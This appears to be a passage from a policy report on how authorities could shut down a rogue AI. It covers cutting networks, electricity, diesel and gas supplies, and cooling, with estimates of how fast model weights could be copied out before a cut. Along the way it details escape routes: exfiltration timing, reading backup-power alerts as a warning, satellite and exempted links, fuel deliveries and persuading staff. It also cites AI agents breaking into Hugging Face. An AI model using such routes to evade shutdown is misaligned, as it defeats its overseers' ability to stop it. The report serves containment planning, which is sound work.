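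A standing shutdown mechanism would also give attackers a new target, and an AI could interfere with it. The Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with a scenario it attributes to science fiction, in which an AI changes the passwords on its own servers and locks out the people trying to stop it. A company in that position could receive a lawful order and be unable to obey it.

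### Deciding and carrying out

Colgan and colleagues think current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it. This criticism is somewhat harsh on the Kill Switch Act, which would make developers build and maintain the means of stopping their own models. But those means work only on machines the developer controls. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) notes that the bill would still rely on private companies to cooperate.

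The bill would probably not cover the firm that runs the cyber agent on the leased rack, because the firm is unlikely to earn $500 million a year from the agent. The agent's developer cannot control it, and the bill gives no duties to the colocation operator, which could open the breaker. The secretary of Homeland Security would have the authority to order a shutdown, but not over anyone who could carry it out. The same would be true of a downloaded model on the scattered servers.

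Sobel's amendment comes closer, because operators would have to install shutdown equipment and practice using it. It would suit the campus best. At a colocation site, the equipment would need to isolate one customer's rack, including any battery supply, without disturbing other customers. The operator would also want protection from being sued by the customer for obeying, especially if the order was a mistake. Without that protection or a written order, an operator that gets a call from a ministry at night has good reason to wait for its lawyers.

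## Cutting the network

An operator who is reluctant to open a breaker may be more willing to pull a network cable. Disconnecting a machine damages nothing, the operator can undo it in minutes, and neighboring machines keep their power and cooling. How thorough the cut must be depends on what the authority wants to prevent. Copying a large model out of a building takes a fast connection, but sending instructions takes very little bandwidth, so a single forgotten link can still carry them after the operator has cut nearly all the capacity.

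### From one machine to one building

The times in the first three rows are estimates, and they start when somebody has decided to act.

| What the cut covers | Who makes it | How long it takes | What may get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| One machine | The server's owner, or staff at the site | Seconds to minutes | A second cable or a remote management port |
| One customer | Colocation operator or cloud provider | Minutes | The customer's accounts and machines elsewhere |
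| One building | Site operator; if it refuses, every carrier that serves the site | Minutes for the operator, hours or days for the carriers | A carrier nobody listed, a mobile or satellite link |
| One country | The government, through telecom companies | About two hours in recent cases | Links across the border, satellite terminals, exempted users |
| The global internet | Nobody alone | No precedent | Private cables, small networks, satellites |

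Even one machine can have several network connections. Servers commonly have a separate port for remote management, which works when the main system is off, so unplugging only the main cable may leave a way in and out. A rented virtual machine has no cable to pull, so the cloud provider blocks its traffic by changing a software rule.

The colocation operator can isolate the rack by switching off its ports and unplugging its cross-connects. It should also separate the rack from the building's internal network. Otherwise, the system might reach another customer's machine and use that machine's connection.

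The campus operator can shut down the routers where the outside fiber arrives. If the operator refuses, the authority needs every carrier to disconnect the campus. Internet providers can remotely disable the lines to the scattered servers, but somebody first has to identify all thousand lines. The system may also detect when the first few are cut.

### Copying against cutting

A system that expects a cut can try to send its weights somewhere else first. The minimum time for this depends only on the size of the file and the speed of the connection:

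time to copy = file size in bits ÷ speed in bits per second

Kimi K2.6 is stored in a 525 GB (4,200 gigabit) file. A 27-billion-parameter model, like the smaller one in the Palisade tests, takes up about 13.5 GB at 4 bits per parameter.

| Speed of the connection | 525 GB file | 13.5 GB file |
|---|---|---|
| 10 Mbit/s | 4.9 days | 3 hours |
| 100 Mbit/s | 12 hours | 18 minutes |
| 1 Gbit/s | 70 minutes | 2 minutes |
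| 10 Gbit/s | 7 minutes | 11 seconds |

Real transfers take longer because the line carries other traffic and the receiving machine has to keep up. An interrupted copy isn't a working model, although a system that had already sent most of the file might send the rest later from another machine.

These times are short compared with how long people take to respond. OpenAI now aims to pause suspicious work within about an hour of the first sign of trouble. In an hour, a 1 Gbit/s line can carry 86% of the 525 GB file, and a 10 Gbit/s line can carry eight complete copies. In July 2026, OpenAI took 5 hours 34 minutes to get from an alert to stopping the first runs, long enough to send nearly five copies at 1 Gbit/s. At 10 Gbit/s, only an automatic cutoff would be fast enough, because one copy takes seven minutes to send, which barely gives an engineer time to answer a page and log in.

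An operator can also slow the copying down by limiting outgoing traffic. The limit has to be low enough that the file takes longer to leave than people take to notice, decide and cut:

highest safe speed = file size ÷ response time

That gives a limit of about 1.2 Gbit/s for a response time of one hour, and 210 Mbit/s for the 5 hours 34 minutes in July. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran their own commands there for about 46 hours before the company cut them off, and a response that slow would require a limit of 25 Mbit/s. At exactly these speeds, the last byte leaves as the cut takes effect, so a careful operator would set the limit well below them.

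A rack running a model that only sends text needs little bandwidth. At roughly five bytes per token, its 100,000 tokens per second come to about 4 Mbit/s. Sending the text a word at a time adds packaging that could multiply this by ten. The operator could still limit the rack to 50 Mbit/s without affecting customers, and sending out the 525 GB file would then take 23 hours.

A speed limit would not catch a system that sent the file out slowly. Sending it over 30 days would take only 1.6 Mbit/s, which is easy to miss among the rack's ordinary traffic. The operator would therefore also have to track the total amount of data leaving and compare it with the amount of text the model should have produced.

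The campus is harder to protect this way. If each of its 560 racks had a 50 Mbit/s allowance, a system that controlled all of them could send a different piece of the file from each and finish in two and a half minutes. A single limit for the whole building would have to allow at least the 2.2 Gbit/s that the campus needs for its text, and the file could leave at that speed in about half an hour.

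Limits on outgoing traffic also do little to stop a system built on an open-weight model from copying itself to another machine. The new machine can download the published weights from a public site, so the old one only has to send the system's instructions, working notes and any changes from fine-tuning, which may be very little data.

### Routing, name lookup and exchange points

Cutting off anything larger than a building means interfering with how networks route traffic to each other. The internet consists of about 200,000 separately run networks, by Vermeer's count. Each one uses the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to its neighbors which blocks of numeric addresses it can deliver traffic to, and the neighbors pass this on. If a network withdraws its announcements, the rest of the internet soon has no path to its machines. A network can also keep announcing its addresses and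 silently discard the traffic that arrives, so its machines look reachable but never answer.

A browser finds a website's numeric address by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), a directory spread over many servers. The root servers at the top of the system point to the servers responsible for endings such as .com. Most computers rarely contact the root servers, because intermediate servers store earlier answers. Blocking name lookup makes websites hard to find but leaves the connections intact, so a program that knows the numeric address can still connect.

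Many networks meet at an internet exchange, so unplugging an exchange removes a lot of capacity at once. The routing system then searches for other paths.

### Iran and Afghanistan

Several governments have cut their whole country off from the internet, doing great economic and human harm, and outsiders have measured these shutdowns. IODA, a Georgia Tech project that tracks outages, uses three signals, described in its *A Comparative Look at Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026). It checks every five minutes which addresses networks are announcing. It sends test messages to about 4.2 million blocks of 256 addresses at least every ten minutes and counts the blocks that respond. It also monitors the stray traffic that connected machines around the world constantly send.

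Iran cut itself off from the global internet on 8 January 2026, during mass protests. Shortly before noon UTC, the state's gateway company, which carries most of the country's international traffic, began by withdrawing nearly all routes for IPv6, the newer addressing system. Traffic on IPv4, the older system that most traffic uses, began to fall at 16:30 and had nearly stopped by 18:45, according to Aceto, Persico and Pescapè (2026), in *Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown*. PPC Land (2026), citing Cloudflare's data, reports a fall of nearly 90% in the first half hour.

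That sequence would work badly against an AI. The IPv6 routes disappeared more than four and a half hours before the main cut, which could have warned a system that monitored routing. At 1 Gbit/s, the system would have had time to send four copies of the 525 GB file abroad.

For IPv4, the gateway company kept announcing the routes but discarded the traffic. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) compared several years of routing data and found that the same happened in 2022. In both years, 80–88% of Iran's address blocks stayed announced, about the normal share, so the announcements alone would not have revealed the shutdown. In 2019, when Iran relied partly on withdrawing routes, the share fell from 85% to 55%.

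Filter.Watch's *IRAN* (2026), a joint analysis with IODA and others, explains that a state would keep the routes because withdrawing them cuts off everybody, whereas discarding traffic at a gateway lets the state readmit chosen users. An authority trying to isolate a rogue AI could use the same method to keep hospitals and banks online, but the AI might then escape through any exempted organization it had already broken into.

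A second Iranian shutdown began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked, and lasted 86 to 88 days by different counts. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka tracked it using daily scans by the company Censys, which searches the whole internet for machines that respond. The number of Iranian machines visible from abroad fell from about 935,000 before the January shutdown to between 10,000 and 11,000, or roughly 1%. On the lowest day, about 3,700 of them responded.

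Some of the infrastructure that stayed reachable was behind the gateway, such as the core of the largest mobile network and the state's own backbone. Other services had never depended on the gateway. Outsiders reached the cloud company ArvanCloud almost entirely through its outposts abroad. The media company SabaIdea kept 5 of its 15 address blocks online because a British content delivery network carried them, and the gateway could not block those addresses without disrupting that network's other customers. A rogue AI that rented machines from a large cloud company might be similarly hard to cut off without disrupting the company's other customers.

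The scans also overstated how many machines were reachable. After each shutdown ended, Censys counted about 3.3 million Iranian machines, 3.6 times as many as before. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka probed these addresses and found that a device at the gateway was sending fake replies, some from addresses that cannot belong to any machine. The number of visible machines had also risen sevenfold in the middle of the second shutdown, while actual reachability stayed at around 2%. An authority checking whether its cut is working should therefore test the connection in several ways, preferably from both sides of the cut.

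If a government cuts only the international links, copies of a rogue AI on a thousand servers inside the country can still coordinate and spread from one server to the next. Iran left its domestic network running during its shutdowns in 2019 and 2025. In January, according to Filter.Watch, it also cut off domestic websites and services, mobile phones and even landlines.

Afghanistan's shutdown of 29 September 2025 was cruder. Doug Madory of the network monitoring company Kentik told DW that the country has no national filtering system like China's but that the Taliban can order telecom companies to disconnect. Service went down shortly after 12:30 UTC. In Cloudflare's data, the number of announced blocks of 256 addresses fell from 604 to 197 within 20 minutes and kept falling for another 90 minutes (Belson, 2025, *Nationwide Internet shutdown in Afghanistan extends localized disruptions*).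 Traffic from Kabul dropped about half an hour after traffic from the other regions. Eight blocks were still announced at the end of the day, some through Pakistan's main telecom company and others through an American provider.

Madory's *Afghanistan Downs Internet to “Prevent Immorality”* (2025) reports that the order also cut off telephone service and that air travel in and out of the country stopped.

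In 20 minutes a 1 Gbit/s line can carry 150 GB, less than a third of the Kimi file. Over the full shutdown of nearly two hours, it could carry the file one and a half times if it was among the last lines cut. Either government might have been quicker with more preparation, but both also had networks that were easy to cut. Iran sends nearly all its traffic through one state company, and Afghanistan has few providers, all within reach of one government. A country with dozens of independent carriers and many cables would probably need longer.

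People also got around the cuts more easily once governments relaxed them. In the first days of the January shutdown, most tools for getting around censorship stopped working, but more of them worked again after partial service returned, according to user reports that Aceto and colleagues cite. According to Kleine Zeitung's *Iranischer Vizepräsident erklärt Internetsperren für gescheitert*, Iran's first vice president, Mohammad Reza Aref, has since declared the country's internet blocks a failure, partly because VPNs (encrypted tunnels that hide where traffic is going) had defeated the state's control. If ordinary citizens can get around a partial block, a capable AI probably can too.

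### Satellite links

Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, does not pass through Iran's gateway, so the state tried to interfere with its radio signals. Starlink terminals need their own position to find the satellites, and they normally get it from GPS. Iran seems to have disrupted both the satellite signals and GPS.

Estimates of how well this worked vary, and none covers the whole country. The most widely repeated is that terminals lost 80% of their data packets. That figure comes from Amir Rashidi of the human rights organization Miaan Group and rests on anonymous user reports, according to Militarnyi's *Persian Tales of a Thousand and One Starlinks* (2026). Euronews (2026), citing Filter.Watch, gives a loss of up to 40% for parts of Tehran. Debugging data from one terminal showed a steady loss of 20% over 24 minutes, along with false GPS signals, according to bne IntelliNews'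 *Iranian GPS spoofing targets Starlink terminals, new research shows* (2026).

Even heavy interference would not stop an AI from communicating. If a rooftop terminal uploads at 10 Mbit/s and loses 40% of its packets, sending the 525 GB model file would take about eight days, assuming the sender only has to repeat what was lost. But the remaining 6 Mbit/s could still carry more text than all the agents on the rack can write, which would be enough to direct an attack.

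Iran also relies on searches. It punishes possession of a terminal with six months to two years in prison, and a telecom expert quoted in UA.News' *Iran says it will continue fight against Starlink* (2026) says the authorities look for terminals with patrols and drones. A government with legal power over the satellite operator could more simply order it to deactivate a terminal, but would still need to know that the terminal existed.

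### Shutting down the global internet

A national cut would not contain an AI that had already spread around the world. In a November 2025 RAND paper (PEA4361-1), Vermeer considers whether the United States, acting alone, could quickly shut down the whole internet to stop such an AI from copying itself further and coordinating its copies. Vermeer examines interference with routing, name lookup and physical connections, and sets out the conditions each would need to succeed.

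To interrupt routing, the largest backbone companies would all withdraw their routes at once, making nearly the entire internet unreachable. The US government would need control over almost all of these companies at the same time, but many are foreign and nobody publishes a definitive list. Monitoring systems might automatically reverse such a sudden change. The plan also assumes that the AI could not set up its own fast routes through smaller networks, an assumption Vermeer thinks may be unrealistic. Another option is to revoke the digital certificates that some networks use to check routes, but too few networks use them for this to work everywhere.

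Name lookup (DNS) would be harder to shut down than its small number of operators suggests. Only 12 organizations operate the 13 root servers, nine of them with headquarters in the United States and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. But they run nearly 2,000 copies of the servers around the world, and all of those would have to go down too. Stored answers would then keep most lookups working for about a day, long enough to send 20 copies of the 525 GB file at 1 Gbit/s. DNS is "a solution to a human problem," Vermeer writes, and the AI could use numeric addresses instead.

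This last objection applies mainly to a very capable system. The Hugging Face attack relayed instructions through public websites, which ordinarily depend on name lookup, so losing it would have disrupted the agents, at least for a while. A site can refuse name lookups to its own machines without anyone shutting down the root servers.

Physically disconnecting the internet would be the most thorough method and the least feasible. Counts of active exchange points range from just over 1,000 to more than 1,500, and there are more than 600 undersea cables in use or planned. Disconnecting them would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites and nearly unanimous agreement between governments. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. But large companies' private network connections, satellites and connections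 within countries would remain.

Slower connections would hinder the AI from copying itself much more than they would hinder its copies from coordinating. If it had only 10 Mbit/s between two continents, sending a trillion-parameter model across would take five days, but a message to an existing copy would arrive almost at once. Since the scenario assumes that copies already exist around the world, coordination is the greater worry.

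Vermeer therefore doubts that a global shutdown would work and stresses that even a successful one would only contain the AI. People would still have to find and remove every copy, and they would have to organize this without the internet while industrial controls, financial systems and public safety services were failing.

### What a disconnected machine can still do

The agents on the isolated rack could keep working and exchanging messages with each other. But they could no longer affect the outside world, so they could not break into other computers, collect payments, send out their weights or coordinate with copies elsewhere. If their tools run on a separate machine, as in the July attack, disconnecting the rack stops the agents from sending those tools instructions, but programs already running there can finish their work.

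Isolation also depends on the people in the building. A technician who plugs in a laptop to diagnose a fault, or takes a disk off site for analysis, may accidentally reconnect the system. A persuasive system that can still display messages on a screen might ask staff to do either.

Isolating a server from the network, unlike cutting its power, doesn't erase its working memory. That memory may show investigators what the agents were doing, which passwords they held and where they had sent copies, so leaving a small system running in isolation for a few hours could be worth the risk.

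The same delay is more dangerous on the campus. If the training data is already on site, a training run doesn't need the internet, and the campus has enough computing power to complete a frontier run in about a month. Whoever reconnected the campus afterward could face a more capable model than the one they had cut off.

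## Cutting electricity

Unlike a network cut, cutting the power would also stop a training run, but only if the site's backup power fails too. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running without the grid. How long a site can run on backup power depends mainly on its fuel supply.

### The first minute

If the utility opens the breaker to the 100 MW campus, backup equipment takes over. The *Incident Review* from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes three designs. In a centralized design, uninterruptible power supplies of 2–5 MW each instantly switch their share of the building to batteries. In a decentralized design, many 3–4 kW units do the same inside the racks. The third design uses a heavy spinning flywheel instead of batteries to keep a generator turning while a clutch connects a diesel engine.

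The batteries only need to last until the generators start. *Diesel vs Gas Generator*, an anonymous web guide and therefore only a rough indication, lists 5–15 minutes of battery power and less than 15 seconds for diesel generators to take over the load. Gas engines take 15–30 seconds and gas turbines longer. Shalin Savalia, who designs data center power systems at Amazon Web Services, writes in Power Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that the building "keeps computing without dropping a transaction".

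Most large sites have many diesel generators of 2–4 MW each, according to Latitude Media's *The data center boom is a diesel generator boom*. An Amazon data center in Manassas, Virginia, has 93 units of 2.5 MW. The campus would need 40 generators of that size, plus spares.

Some AI sites are more exposed to a power cut. Microsoft said in November 2025 that its Fairwater site in Atlanta relies on a dependable grid supply and has no on-site generation or uninterruptible power supplies for its AI chips. At a site built that way, the chips would stop as soon as the utility cut the power.

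Elsewhere, a grid cut mostly warns the AI. Power supplies commonly report when they are running on batteries so that servers can save their work. A rogue AI that could read those reports would know within seconds that grid power was gone, and might have days to respond. A 1 Gbit/s line can carry about 40 copies of the 525 GB model file in 48 hours, so an authority should cut the network first.

### Northern Virginia, 2024 to 2026

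Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centers, and several power failures there have tested their switch to backup power. At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a 230 kV line from lightning failed. Automatic equipment tried to re-energize the line three times from each end, which caused six dips in voltage within 82 seconds. None lasted longer than 66 milliseconds, but about 1,500 MW of data center load moved to backup power.

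NERC found that the data centers' own equipment, not the utility, had disconnected the load. Most of it was disconnected by a control scheme that counts voltage dips. Typically, after three dips within a minute, the scheme transfers the site to backup power and keeps it there until somebody reconnects it by hand. About 1,260 MW left the grid at the third dip and stayed off for hours. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts when 60 data centers dropped off* puts the number of sites at 60. Its headline is more alarming than NERC's review, which says that neither frequency nor voltage reached a dangerous level.

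A larger event followed on 22 July 2026. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026) gives a timeline that includes findings from Dominion, the local utility. At 07:56 a conductor pulled out of its sleeve on another 230 kV line. Within half a minute, 2,970 MW of data center load had moved to backup power. This loss of demand raised the local voltage, which about a minute later caused another 1,099 MW to disconnect. The net loss was about 3,800 MW, the largest of its kind that PJM, the regional grid operator, has recorded. The data centers returned to the grid within 30 minutes.

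Both events are good evidence that backup systems at many sites can take over without warning. They are weaker evidence of how long those systems can last, since the grid was available again almost immediately. A fire at a Loudoun County substation in summer 2025 was more like a deliberate cut. The data centers the substation served ran on backup power for "several days", according to a statement by the state's environmental regulator quoted by The BayNet.

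### Dropping many sites at once

Power stations have to produce as much electricity as customers use at every moment. When a large amount of demand disappears, the generators briefly produce too much and speed up, so the grid's frequency rises above 60 Hz. Voltage also rises because less power is flowing through the lines. In 2024 the frequency peaked at 60.047 Hz, and voltage rose 7% above its nominal level. In 2026 the frequency reached 60.092 Hz. Operators brought the voltage down by disconnecting capacitor banks, which raise voltage, and switching on reactors, which lower it.

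Losing the campus would barely affect the grid, since its 100 MW would have been a thousandth of PJM's demand on that July morning. Cutting off a whole region's data centers would have a much larger effect. Dominion gives maximum loads of 4,248 MW for the Loudoun cluster and 2,186 MW for the one in Prince William County. Together that is 1.7 times what PJM lost in July 2026, although the two clusters may not peak at the same time.

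PJM reported no significant reliability impact from the July event, though people saw lights flicker from Washington to Chicago, according to 404 Media. NERC warns that the risk grows with the size of the loss. The second wave in 2026 also shows that a cut could spread further than an authority intended, because disconnecting one group of sites might push others onto their generators.

PJM brought supply and demand back within limits in nine minutes. An authority could therefore disconnect large sites in steps about ten minutes apart, with the grid operator reducing output from power stations in between. Cutting power to every site at once would gain little, because sites with working backup would keep running after the grid cut. It matters more to cut the network connections first and all together, since ten minutes is long enough for an AI running at all the sites to copy its weights elsewhere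 over a fast connection.

New rules may reduce accidental disconnections. In July 2026 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission ordered NERC to submit enforceable standards for computing sites by the end of the year. Minimum requirements for staying connected through a disturbance should follow in 2027. These requirements would not stop generators from starting after a deliberate cut, but the accompanying register would name the owners and operators of large sites. Wharton reports a draft threshold of 50 MW for the register, and Power Magazine reports 20 MW. Either threshold would include the campus but not the scattered servers.

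### How long the diesel lasts

A diesel generator burns about 0.07 gallons per kilowatt-hour. *The Fuel Equation Behind Data Center Reliability*, from the fuel supplier Mansfield Energy, estimates that northern Virginia's data centers, at 4,140 MW, would need nearly 7 million gallons a day, or about 0.07 per kilowatt-hour. Enchanted Rock's *Refueling Diesel* gives 73 gallons per megawatt-hour, or 0.073 per kilowatt-hour. Enchanted Rock sells gas-powered backup and has a reason to make diesel look impractical, but its figure is close to Mansfield's.

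For the campus at full load:

100,000 kW × 0.07 = 7,000 gallons an hour, or 168,000 gallons a day

Kelly's *The Diesel Dilemma Series*, also written for Enchanted Rock, gives 48 hours as the typical on-site diesel supply, which would be 336,000 gallons at the campus.

| Time since the utility opened the breaker | What powers the campus | Diesel left |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a second | Batteries | 336,000 gallons |
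| A minute | Generators | 336,000 gallons |
| 1 hour | Generators | 329,000 gallons |
| 24 hours | Generators | 168,000 gallons |
| 48 hours | Nothing, unless trucks have arrived | None |

At a more typical 60–80% of full load, the same fuel would last 60–80 hours. Two or three days is too short for a frontier training run, which would take the campus about a month, but long enough to finish one that was nearly complete.

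Whoever controls the computers can also stretch the fuel by switching most of them off. One generator could supply the roughly 1.6 MW that ten racks and their cooling would draw, and it would burn about 110 gallons an hour. At that rate, 336,000 gallons would last about four months. The site would need a way to pump fuel from all its tanks to the same few generators, and someone would have to service the engines. If both were possible, the campus could keep about 30,000 agents running, though it could no longer train a large model.

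### Fuel trucks and air permits

If deliveries continue, a site can run on diesel for much longer than its tanks alone would allow. Mansfield Energy's estimate of 40 trucks an hour for northern Virginia implies about 7,300 gallons per truck. At that size, the campus would need about 23 trucks a day, or roughly one an hour. A fuel terminal can load four to six trucks an hour, according to Enchanted Rock's *The Diesel Dilemma Series*, so one terminal could supply the campus and still serve other customers.

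Much larger sites would have more trouble getting enough fuel. At 1,246 MW, a site the size of Colossus 2 would need 12 trucks an hour if it ran entirely on diesel, which is the full output of two or three terminals. During a regional blackout, it would also compete with hospitals and water treatment plants for fuel. Deliberately cutting power to a single site would not cause such a shortage, so the authority would have to block the deliveries itself.

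The campus's supplier could refuse to deliver, but diesel is easy to buy elsewhere. Stopping trucks at the gate would be more reliable, because tankers are easy to spot and few sites have more than a handful of entrances that can take them. The authority would still have to wait for the site's fuel tanks to run dry, without knowing how full they were at the start.

Air permits limit how long generators may run, but they are a poor way to shut generators down. The permit that Virginia DEQ (2025), the state's environmental regulator, issued for an Amazon data center in Loudoun County covers 26 generators of 2.5 MW and three smaller ones. Each may run for up to 500 hours a year, or about three weeks. A separate, tighter limit allows the 26 large units to burn at most 684,610 gallons of fuel in total in any 365 days, and less if the smaller ones also run. Running together at full load (65 MW),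 the large units would use that up in about six days.

The permit allows a site to run its generators in an emergency when it loses power suddenly for reasons beyond the operator's control. A government cut could well qualify, although a lawyer might argue that an operator who had refused an order to shut down had caused it. Giving advance notice of the cut might not prevent the site from using its generators, because since September 2025 Virginia has also allowed their use in some planned outages, if sites receive no more than 14 days' notice and meet other conditions, according to the National Law Review.

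Exceeding a limit can bring a notice of violation or civil charges, but these would arrive long after the emergency. Northern Virginia Magazine reports that when residents complained about a Vantage data center that had run its generators for almost 24 hours after a power failure, the regulator's director replied that the agency had "no regulatory authority to stop these actions". The regulator may not know that generators are running. e-mc2.gr's *Data Centers in PJM Grid Can Rely Solely on Generators* describes a federal order that let data centers run on their generators during a winter storm. Virginia could not say afterward how many had done so, because operators don't have to report it.

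Replacing diesel generators with batteries could make a grid cut much more effective. OPIS's *Data Center Expansion Increases Demand for Diesel Fuel* describes a proposal from the Better Data Center Project to use several hours of battery capacity instead of diesel in most outages. Latitude Media puts the cost of a four-hour battery at about $1,300 per kilowatt, compared with roughly $1,000 for generators. A campus with four hours of batteries and no diesel would lose power about four hours after a grid cut, and fuel deliveries could not keep it running.

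### Campuses with their own power plants

Some AI companies are now building their main power supply on site because the grid cannot connect them fast enough. In *As data centers go off-grid, utilities face new cost and planning risks*, Owens and Bazilian (2026) infer from industry disclosures that a meaningful share of new data center capacity could supply some or all of its own power by 2030. They write that many of these sites are choosing not to rely on the grid at all. A utility could not cut the power to those sites.

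A reliable total is hard to find, but individual projects show the scale. *Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust?* (2026) describes a Utah campus where Caterpillar is installing 4 GW of gas generators, more than the city of Austin uses and 40 times the demand of the test campus. A company backed by former energy secretary Rick Perry plans a Texas complex with four nuclear reactors and three gas plants, though plans this large are often scaled back or delayed.

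According to NRDC's *The AI Boom Is Stressing the Grid*, the plant proposed for Stargate's Abilene campus could emit more than 7.8 million tons of greenhouse gases a year. Gas plants typically emit roughly half a ton per megawatt-hour, so that would mean generating nearly 1.8 GW all year, about twice what Epoch AI estimates the campus can draw today. In Memphis, xAI brought in gas turbines to start its first Colossus site quickly. Elon Musk puts the eventual need of that site and two others nearby at almost 2 GW, according to an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

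A utility can still cut power to a data center supplied by a new gas plant if the utility owns the plant. In Louisiana, for example, the utility Entergy is building three gas plants for a Meta data center, and it can cut the supply because it owns them. Cutting the power is harder when the customer or its contractor runs the plant.

### Closing the gas valve

Gas turbines, gas engines and most fuel cells (which turn gas into electricity without burning it) need a continuous supply from a pipeline. Loudoun County (2025) lists pipeline gas among the power sources for microgrids, local networks with their own generation, and notes that such projects are already under way. Sites that run on pipeline gas store little or none of it, so they are easier to cut off than sites with diesel tanks.

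A plant that uses 9,000 British thermal units of gas per kilowatt-hour, a common figure for engines and smaller turbines, would burn about 870,000 cubic feet an hour to supply the campus. A mile of 12-inch pipe at 600 pounds per square inch holds roughly 180,000 cubic feet, enough for about 12 minutes. The turbines would stop sooner because they need a minimum gas pressure.

In the United States, a large site gets gas either from a local gas utility or directly from a transmission pipeline run by a company such as Williams or Kinder Morgan. The gas passes through a metering station with a shutoff valve, usually at the edge of the site. Closing that valve cuts off only that site, while closing a valve on the main line could also cut off towns and power stations farther along. Pipeline companies staff their control rooms around the clock but, like electric utilities, they lack rules for such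 a cut.

The authority may also need several companies to act together, because a campus with both a gas plant and a grid connection can switch to one when it loses the other. It may also have diesel generators or large batteries. In Memphis, the city-owned utility sells electricity, gas and water, so it could cut off several supplies to the first Colossus site. Turbines for Colossus 2 are across the state line in Mississippi, outside the city's jurisdiction.

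Data center campuses that need their own power quickly most often choose gas, so for now closing the pipeline is a useful way to cut their electricity. This would not stop a reactor, which runs for a year or more between refuelings, or solar panels with batteries, which need no fuel. At those sites, only the plant's operators or someone who could reach the cables between the plant and the computers could cut the power.

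### Opening breakers inside the building

Backup power cannot reach the computers once somebody opens the breakers between them and the batteries. With centralized power supplies of 2–5 MW each, the campus's 83 MW of computing equipment would have between 17 and 42 of them, plus spares. Staff could open the output breaker on each one in minutes. Many American machine rooms also have an emergency power-off button, which disconnects the equipment in the room, including its battery supply.

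In NERC's decentralized design, the batteries are in the racks, so a rack can run for some minutes after staff open the circuit that feeds it. Staff would then have to switch off the rack's own battery units or wait for them to drain.

Cutting power from inside the building requires either the operator's cooperation or an electrician with access, protective equipment and accurate drawings of the site. A crew that opened the wrong breaker could injure someone or leave a second supply connected. The shutdown should not depend on control software that the AI may have compromised.

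| What the authority does at the campus | Who has to act | When the chips stop |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the utility's breaker | Utility | When fuel deliveries fail, perhaps after weeks |
| Also blocks fuel trucks | Utility and police | After two or three days at normal load; after months for a few racks |
| Cuts both grid and gas, at a site with a gas plant | Utility and pipeline company | After minutes or hours on batteries; after days if there is also diesel |
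| Opens the breakers behind the batteries | Site staff, or an electrician with access | Within minutes |

Cutting the outside power supply is most useful when the operator refuses to help and the authority cannot safely enter. Even then, its main effect may be to put pressure on the operator, because running on diesel costs money and uses up the fuel reserve. At $4 a gallon, the campus would burn about $670,000 of diesel a day, which a company whose AI earns it tens of millions of dollars a day could easily afford. If police can keep fuel trucks out, they can probably also escort an electrician onto the site, so a blockade of several days makes sense only if entering is dangerous.

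### The rack and the scattered servers

Cutting outside power works even less well against the rack, because the colocation building's generators would then supply every customer. If the other customers moved their work elsewhere to save fuel, the tanks would last longer for the rack the authority wanted to stop. The rack and its cooling need only about 260 gallons of diesel a day, which a pickup truck with a small tank could deliver.

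If the colocation operator cuts off the rack instead, it has to open every circuit that feeds the rack. There are usually at least two, with separate power supplies, so that the customer's machines keep running if one fails. Opening only one would set off an alarm but leave the machines running.

If the servers are scattered, the constant load of one in a house would stand out in the utility's meter data, although electric heating or a home business might also cause a high load. In an office building, the server's load would probably be hard to distinguish from that of the lights, lifts and air conditioning.

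Many American smart meters contain a switch that lets the utility disconnect a house remotely, so one command could stop a server in a house with no backup power. Meters on larger buildings often lack this switch, and disconnecting the building would cut off everyone else in it. An authority that knew only which neighborhood the server was in could shut off the local power line, but that might cut off a thousand homes.

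Backup power is cheap at this scale. A typical home battery stores about 13.5 kWh, enough to run the server and its cooling for a little over an hour. A portable diesel generator would need about 20 gallons a day, too little for anyone to identify the buyer. An authority would do better to send someone to unplug the machine, or to ask its owner, who may not know what it is running, to shut it down. If all 1,000 servers were in the United States, they could be spread across many of the country's roughly 3,000 electric utilities, and each utility would need its own list of addresses.

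## Stopping the cooling

A campus with enough diesel to run for days can run for only minutes without cooling. Its generators also power the pumps and chillers, so cooling resumes after a grid cut unless someone on site turns it off.

### How fast a rack heats up

Because nearly all of a rack's electricity becomes heat, its temperature rises quickly once the coolant stops carrying that heat away. The rate depends on the rack's power and on how much material there is to warm:

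temperature rise per second = power ÷ (mass × specific heat)

Specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram by one degree, about 4,190 joules for water. For a 130 kW rack with 100 kg of water in its cooling loop:

130,000 ÷ (100 × 4,190) ≈ 0.31 °C per second

At that rate, the water warms by 30 degrees in about 97 seconds.

The 100 kg is an assumption. Introl's *GB200 NVL72 Deployment*, a vendor's blog post and a weak source, puts the loop at 200 litres, which would double the time to just over three minutes. *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* (2026) also counts the chips, cold plates and copper pipework as absorbing heat. If half a tonne of metal warmed along with the 200 litres, the temperature rise would take a little over four minutes.

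A rack may have less than 30 degrees of margin, however. The server maker QCT (2025) says coolant should enter an NVL72 rack at no more than 45°C. Coolant commonly enters at about 27°C, so 100 kg of water would reach that limit in under a minute. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* describes newer racks that can run continuously on coolant that enters at 45°C, which saves energy but leaves less margin if the cooling fails.

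This arithmetic applies when the chillers stop but the pumps keep the water moving. If the pumps stop, each chip heats only the metal and water next to it. A 1,000-watt chip on a kilogram of copper would warm by about 2.6 degrees a second, or 30 degrees in 12 seconds.

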